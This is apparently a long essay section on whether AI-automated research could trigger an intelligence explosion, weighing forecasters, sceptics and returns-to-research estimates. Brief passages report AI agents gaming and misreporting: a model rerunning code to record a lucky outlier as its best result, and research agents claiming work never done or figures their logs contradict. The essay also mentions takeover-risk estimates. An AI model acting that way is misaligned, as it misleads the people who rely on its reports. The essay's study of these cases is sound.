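Cindy Wu argues that developers have to find a score worth improving before they can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas, such as good judgement, into something a computer can measure without the model learning to cheat. Patel replies that good measures exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that better learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at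 generating images.

I think this reply is partly right. How well a model predicts unseen text is a solid measure that has guided years of progress, and an improvement that shows up on many unrelated tests is probably real. But none of Patel's measures tests whether a model can run a project for six months, and models do cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a small example. After making a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. A company with thousands of such agents might record much more progress than it actually makes.

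Wu also argues that somebody has to produce the data. Patel has evidence on this point from a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. These researchers knew machine learning and didn't need to be experts in medicine or law.

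That is a good answer for pre-training, because automated researchers could take over the same work. It doesn't cover the later stages, in which developers train a model on practical tasks. Reed's complaint was about those stages, since hardly anybody has recorded how people run companies or negotiate. Patel's position is therefore more convincing for AI that is superb at building AI than for AI that soon afterwards matches the best experts in every field.

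### Christiano and the gradual path

Patel's forecast of superintelligence in every field depends on the wider abilities following. Christiano's warning about a system trained entirely inside a data centre requires less, because such a system could be dangerous while still clumsy at many ordinary jobs. In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press ahead at full speed.

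Christiano's immediate worry is the loop inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI development is increasingly automated, and that this rapidly increases the quality and quantity of labour going into it. Christiano also thinks AI companies are too easy to steal from. If China stole the model or the methods in the middle of an explosion, the company that built the model could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their secrets. Yudkowsky's local explosion also depended on secrecy, so weak security would let the explosion spread to a second country without slowing it.

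Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, even though this world seems very different from the gradual build-up in "Takeoff speeds".

Companies have sold one slightly better model after another, as Christiano expected. But each model can transform the economy before a better one arrives only if businesses have enough time to adapt to it. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool. If automated research cuts the gap between major advances to a few months, several better models will exist before the economy has adapted to the first. Progress in the laboratory could then be fairly smooth and still surprise the rest of the world.

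### What companies sell and what they keep

Even if the loop closes inside the companies, their products matter because of coding. A company that trains a better coding agent improves its product and its own research tools at once, which Kurzweil's speech-recognition company couldn't do. A manager who wants more sales and a researcher who wants faster experiments will ask for many of the same improvements, such as fewer bugs and longer unsupervised work.

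Some forecasters treat AI companies' revenue as a sign of how close the companies are to automating their own research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an "automated coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were estimating when that point would come in two new ways. They preferred the one based on how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers, and the other used the companies' revenue. Revenue is a useful guide to the automation of research only if customers are paying for roughly the skill that research needs.

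But the company doesn't have to sell its best model straight away. Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. On 7 April it announced that only selected partners would have access, for defensive cybersecurity. The model it released to the public on 9 June was a new one, Claude Fable 5, so for fifteen weeks its staff had a much better model than the public could buy. Patel treats these as one model, reporting that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February and released it in June.

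Anthropic said it delayed the release because of the model's hacking abilities, so this isn't an example of a company keeping a research tool to itself. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system also ran on a model that the company had not yet released. Whatever the motive, such a delay gives the company's own researchers a head start. The head start probably didn't help much in early 2026, because Anthropic judged at the time that Mythos Preview's unusually large gains had not come from AI speeding up the company's research. It would help more if the next model could do a large share of the research.

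The June release also introduced a gap in what the model will do for different users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two are the same model with different safeguards, and only trusted partners get Mythos 5. Fable 5 has filters that detect attempts to accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, and pass those requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers who may take fewer precautions. The filters are narrow and should affect very few customers, but they let the company sell the coding skill while keeping to itself the use that matters most for the loop.

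As long as a better model speeds up AI research only a little, selling it widely is the best way to pay for the next one. The more it speeds up research, the more a company gains by delaying its release and using its chips for experiments instead of customers. Sales could therefore pay for building a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, then become less important to it, although the company would still need to convince investors to keep paying for the chips.

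### From writing code to choosing experiments

The weakest step in this argument is from coding skill to research judgement. An AI that writes excellent code may still be bad at deciding what to try, noticing that a result is too good to be true, or dropping a project that isn't working. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models hold researchers back wherever the models have weak judgement or can't check their own work (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). He said a model may write far more code than a person, but "it doesn't make you 100X more productive". He also said that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after about a month.

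Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports him. The model passed the level Anthropic had set for top human performance on all its automated research tests, yet the company didn't think it was close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 people there, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. They reported weaknesses that included taste, verification and managing ambiguous week-long tasks.

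Judgement matters so much because experiments use up compute. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 serious experiments a month. If one idea in twenty works, it gets five improvements. A team with better taste, whose ideas work one time in five, gets twenty from the same chips. Ten times as many agents writing code would still have to share the 100 experiments. (The numbers are invented, but any company with a limited stock of chips faces the same problem.)

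Defenders of the view reply that persistence can partly make up for poor judgement. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI's improvements might be less intelligent than those of human computer scientists, but that it might make many more of them and use each one in its search for the next. They add that agents can first try ideas on very small models, where experiments need little compute. This helps most with improvements that show up at small scale.

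The other reply is that judgement is a skill like any other, and models will learn it. Unlike Reed's managers and negotiators, an AI company has a detailed record of thousands of experiments and their results, which a model could practise predicting. I find this the better reply, but while it is a reason to expect progress, it gives little indication of how fast that progress will come. One method that Lifland and colleagues use to date this progress extends recent growth in research taste in a straight line, which assumes that judgement will keep improving at the same pace.

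Their earliest date, February 2027, depends on an even stronger assumption. In the typical run of the forecasting model that gives this date, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That June, Anthropic had rated its most capable model well below its human engineers at AI research and development. Both can be true only if models improved enormously over the summer, or if a model can be well below a company's engineers overall and still choose experiments as well as its median researcher.

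## The view that growth stays gradual

Many people who follow AI closely expect it to keep improving quickly but doubt that an explosion will follow. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the view they reject into three claims. The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. The sceptics' best evidence is against the third claim, but an intelligence explosion requires only the first.

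### Four stages and their speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical case in an essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it. They expect the same of AI, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and over a longer period they reorganise their work around them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk with the same title, gives an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage:

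| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last few problems before a product works |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
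| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the later stages. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. If a legal tool sometimes invents a precedent, somebody has to check all its work.

Adaptation usually takes longest. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else as it was. The large gains came later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, a change that better motors would not have sped up much.

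A profession sometimes hardly shrinks even when AI does well at its central task. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability at which radiologists clearly beat AI.

None of this would slow down an AI laboratory unless slow adoption also slowed invention. Narayanan thinks it does. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises the argument using self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Such systems have to learn from their failures in real conditions. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to use the systems while the developer is still removing the bugs. Reed's case against the isolated data centre is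 very similar, and neither argument applies to work that an AI company can practise on its own computers.

### How far AI has spread

How fast AI adoption looks depends on whether surveys count employees or firms. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) put the share of American firms using AI at only around 7%, with little use in construction, wholesale trade and small businesses. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share is much higher among employees partly because they can start using a chatbot on their own.

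The depth of use matters more for the economy. In a talk, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that people get a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

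Later data weakens one of their examples. They argued that ChatGPT's rapid early growth soon slowed, since it took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. But OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The European figures also show the share of firms using AI rising by almost half in a single year, so "slow" describes the depth of AI use better than its spread.

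The historical comparison is less decisive than either side suggests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the initial uptake of AI has no precedent, while its integration into the economy is shallower. But electricity also took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. We should therefore expect a few years of disappointing statistics even from a technology that will eventually transform the economy, and we can't use them to predict how fast the rest of the process will go.

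### The sceptics in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to their opponents on the technology. In the 2025 guide they thought the AI community was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They also argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

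Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously enough to test for it regularly. They announce a new research organisation, STABL, and describe its position with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles. Many AI executives think superintelligence will remove the obstacles. Surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people know the obstacles well but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. Few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, which is why the paper calls this quadrant "missing".

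Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a critic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critic about the trials but would also ask how to make them faster, for example by doing more testing in computer simulations.

This is a reasonable position, but it no longer rules out an intelligence explosion. An AI company could make ten years of AI progress in one year while hospitals were still testing the drugs its previous model had found. The position does rule out a rapid transformation of everything else, but only if AI doesn't help with its own adoption. Believers in rapid diffusion reply that advanced systems could learn how an organisation works and solve their own deployment problems, which older technologies such as the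 electric motor couldn't do. But a more capable AI can't make a five-year follow-up of patients take less than five years, and air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

*ai is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not imply that AI is a normal technology. Effects may well arrive gradually at first, since the early part of an explosive curve looks much like slower growth.

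### Thorstad's five premises

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI might reach roughly human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will then keep getting smarter at an accelerating rate until they exceed us by about as much as we exceed mice.

**An intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.** If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, that increase would still take twenty years. Defenders of an explosion usually assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to one from 1960 that closely fitted the growth of world population and predicted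 that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and the population is about eight billion.

The comparison is a good warning against extending a curve without asking what drives it. But Thorstad's standard for an intelligence explosion is very demanding. Chan and colleagues define one as years of progress compressed into months, which doesn't require a gain anything like the difference between a mouse and a human. More evidence is also available now than in 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, although one doubling is far from sustained acceleration.

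**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years.

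This premise is the strongest, but it doesn't establish that progress must slow down, because chip companies kept Moore's law going by doing more and more research. In a software feedback loop, AI would supply the extra effort. Evidence from drug and crop research can't show whether that effort would grow fast enough to keep progress from slowing.

**Bottlenecks** and **physical constraints** are closely related. If progress requires several things at once, the one that improves most slowly will hold back the rest. Transistors can't shrink indefinitely, and chips need energy and expensive factories. In a 2026 essay, the computer scientist Mark Riedl also expects a slow take-off because data and compute are scarce. Scarce chips constrain the software loop less than the two chip loops, though researchers still need chips for experiments.

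**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves. It also notes that the number of transistors on a chip has risen 33-millionfold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

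Whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent over a series of games. Steady gains in points are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. This is the weakest of the five premises because we can infer little from it about what the extra intelligence can do.

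The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the intelligence explosion hypothesis, argues that small differences in ability can make an enormous difference to the result. His example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at designing things than an average person, yet helped to produce the computer, which an average person would never have done. But this example covers only one step, and if Hanson is right, later steps would be harder.

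### Chollet and the surroundings of a mind

AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that people who expect an explosion misunderstand intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's summary that intelligence is "situational" and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Somebody born 10,000 years ago could have had as good a brain as any scientist today, but would have learned a language with a small vocabulary and never seen writing. Chollet thinks the environment now limits what people can do more than their brains do, and that a machine with a better brain would run into the same limit.

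François Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real, but in an interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*) he says it typically doesn't produce an explosion because "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science. Scientists use the tools and knowledge science produces to do more science, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks science advances at a roughly constant rate. In his 2017 essay, he judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and that mathematics was advancing little faster than in 1920.

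That judgement relies on rating how significant each discovery was. Kurzweil's milestones cluster near the present while Chollet's are spread evenly, and both patterns depend heavily on who does the rating. Researchers and funding are much easier to count, so it is fairly safe to say that science has needed far more of both to keep up its pace.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the environment. Yudkowsky said that this description fits humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also pointed to recent Go programs, which had improved extremely fast without rewriting themselves.

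Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so it is the easiest kind of environment for a machine to learn in. Chollet's example of the ancient brain is a bigger problem for his argument, because civilisation has accelerated enormously in 10,000 years with almost no change in the brain. Improving the surroundings can therefore be a powerful feedback loop on its own. AI companies train better models and also improve the models' surroundings, by giving them better tools, more data and other agents to work with.

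### Companies that are their own first customers

Slow diffusion explains why a hospital or a law firm might take ten years to reorganise around AI, but it explains much less about an AI company. The company's engineers built the tool, they don't need anyone's approval to use it on their own code, and they can try a new model on the day it finishes training. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case, using AI on a scale that no ordinary office comes close to. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of them use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. OpenAI's own November report puts the median researcher at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year.

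So the speed limits in Narayanan's table mostly apply to the routes that depend on the rest of the economy. If businesses adopt AI slowly, the models Patel describes have less experience to pool, the general automation Erdil and Barnett describe takes longer, and AI companies earn less money to spend on chips. But the software feedback loop can continue as long as investors replace the missing revenue. In that case, slow adoption would make an explosion more concentrated and more surprising.

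The sceptics' remaining argument is that AI companies can't yet hand over the hardest parts of research to AI. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended ones. Their best evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

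The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

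However, the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. In dozens of rounds, these AI reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Current models are apparently better at recognising a weak study than at improving it, though training may be able to fix that.

Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and several of the people who ran the test are prominent sceptics. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though, nearly all the same failures appeared. Other groups have found similar weaknesses:

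- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine agents on follow-up projects suggested by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.
- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

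The result from Owen and Bye is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because their test measured only whether the method worked. Patel argues that an AI company doesn't need to understand a new method as long as it works, and a badly written paper would matter little to such a company. However, the test covered only one technique, and all three tests required the agents to work alone, although a feedback loop doesn't need them to do so at the start.

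The sceptics' own group has also produced a result that counts against their view. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, after forgetting where it had stored login details. The task was easy for a programmer, but it involved the kind of tedious, real-world steps that sceptics expect to delay products.

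### Proofs and forecasts

The strongest evidence against the sceptical case in 2026 has come from mathematics. In November, after OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean, certifies that the proof is correct. Chollet's remark about mathematics was defensible in 2017 but is now out of date. AI found new ideas in number theory even though they had become harder to find.

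These proofs don't close the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because a computer can check every step. But they do count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few real tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people because people can calculate only so much. Proving theorems now looks more like chess than almost anyone expected, and some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, have equally clear measures of success.

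Forecasting is a fairer test, since Narayanan and Kapoor chose it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams, because such people already get close to the best accuracy the available information allows. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP. But AI has not yet beaten teams of professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question.

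The professionals' lead fell from 20 points in spring 2025 to about this size by spring 2026. The bots caught up within a year and then stopped gaining for at least one season. If they stay level with the professionals for another year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that some tasks have a ceiling not far above the best human teams.

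## How fast returns to AI research diminish

Almost nobody in this debate denies that AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The disagreement is about whether AI can supply extra researchers fast enough to compensate. Kokotajlo expects that it can, Erdil doubts that it can for long with a fixed stock of chips, and Thorstad expects the growing difficulty to outweigh the extra researchers. In the standard economic equation for this problem, a single number determines the outcome.

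### The growth equation

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. Let E be research effort, which at first is the number of human researchers. Then, leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

growth rate of S = E^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same researchers improve software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as good.

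If β is positive, a fixed staff makes slower and slower progress. Steady growth requires E^λ to rise at the same rate as S^β, so S must grow λ/β times as fast as E. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Economists can therefore estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort.

Now suppose AI takes over all the research while the stock of chips stays the same. Whenever S doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. In suitable units E = S, and the equation becomes

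growth rate of S = S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, better software makes software improve faster. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays constant.

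When λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table sets the first doubling at 12 months and shows the total months elapsed by the end of each later one.

| Doublings | Size (start = 1) | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | 36 | 32 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 118 | 60 | 48 | 34 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 642 | 120 | 75 | 40 |
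| No limit | infinite | never | never | 110 | 41 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | | 1.35 times as long | the same | 0.89 times as long | 0.71 times as long |

The dates for reaching infinity are the sums of shrinking geometric series. For r = 2 the sum is 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, and for r = 1.2 it is 12 / (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months. The r = 1 column is Kurzweil's basic model, in which λ and β are both 1.

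If r is only slightly above the threshold of 1, progress accelerates very little. A thousandfold improvement in software makes progress about three times as fast as at the start if r = 1.2, and 32 times as fast if r = 2. Software must also eventually reach some physical limit, where r falls to zero, so with r only slightly above 1 it might get there before anyone noticed much acceleration. Duplicated work weakens the acceleration further. With λ = 0.5, the date at which the model reaches infinity for r = 2 moves from 41 months to 75.

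An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson expect AI to add the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon after it can do all the work of AI research, so the pace would jump before diminishing returns could slow it much. They suppose that software then doubles in a month. Even at r = 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly gains from better software and more chips combined. A company could therefore stop buying chips and still progress at something like the current pace for a year, starting from systems that can already do AI research.

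### What chips and older software suggest

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It is the source of Thorstad's figure for chips: keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

The same figure still gives a high r when put into the equation. If chips doubled in density every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of chip density, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar values of r based on research spending: about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both may be too high, because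 manufacturers also improved through practice and larger scale.

So research can get much harder while r stays far above 1. Chip progress didn't explode because better chips did not replace the people who designed them, whose number grew by only about 7% a year. But the r of 5 for chips can't carry over directly to an automated loop, because much of the extra spending on chip research paid for more expensive experiments, which additional automated researchers wouldn't supply.

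For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the different authors who published on computer vision and deep learning. The estimated range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, and would be wider if the average researcher got better or worse over the decade. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It divides the typical algorithm's 28% annual efficiency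 gain by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, to get 4.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for things these data leave out. Improvements made to models after the main training might double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess for r is then 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with no new chips, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%.

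The adjustments are sensible, but they are judgements, and they are large enough to change whether r is above or below 1. The published data for image recognition are already consistent with either. After one or two possible doublings and then a halving, the range still includes values above and below 1.

### The estimates of 2026

Later estimates cover research closer to language models but don't settle the question. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

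That is much quicker than in the table above, because the starting pace is different. Under the simple equation, progress becomes ten times as fast once nine-tenths of the time to the infinite date has passed. For that to happen in eighteen months, the first doubling must take about two months if r is 1.2, or nearly six months if r is 1.9. The forecast therefore depends on both r and the pace of progress when AI takes over.

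Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research inputs, including both people and chips, also triple. But they also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when the measure covers everything developers do to a model. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, r would be 2.1. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which value is closer to the truth, partly because reliable figures for training compute mostly stop in 2024.

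Their calculation also covers the present, when AI does only part of the research. An r of 1 is then not enough, because better software increases total research effort less than proportionally. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this measure, the loop has roughly three-fifths of the strength it needs, and the authors think it is getting stronger.

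In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the idea of a single S. In the standard equation, enough mediocre researchers always equal one brilliant researcher, so some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

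An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does the easy tasks almost for free and everyone waits for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
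|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns in capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The efficiency figure is the ratio of two annual rates. The compute needed for a fixed standard of work has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the staff of leading laboratories has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. The capability figure uses METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more compute. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

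That last step makes the capability figure look too comfortable because it assumes that only length makes a task hard. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short on judgement, not on engineering. If judgement is a separate obstacle, being able to complete longer tasks won't be enough to remove it.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it is only the share of simulations in which the uncertain inputs combined to produce one. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input to measure. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

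Even at the central estimate of r = 1.07, with λ = 1, software would have to become a thousand times more efficient before progress was 60% faster than when AI took over the research. If the true value of r is close to that, most of the acceleration would come from the initial jump in the number of researchers, and little from the feedback loop.

### Experiments need chips

All these estimates use data from a period when companies were buying many more chips every year. Some of the progress that economists credit to researchers may have come from the extra experiments those chips made possible.

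*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers can replace compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes, and plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce compute.

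The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which Erdil and Barnett took from American manufacturing. If it is above 1, an explosion needs r above 1, as in the ordinary case. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually limits useful research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

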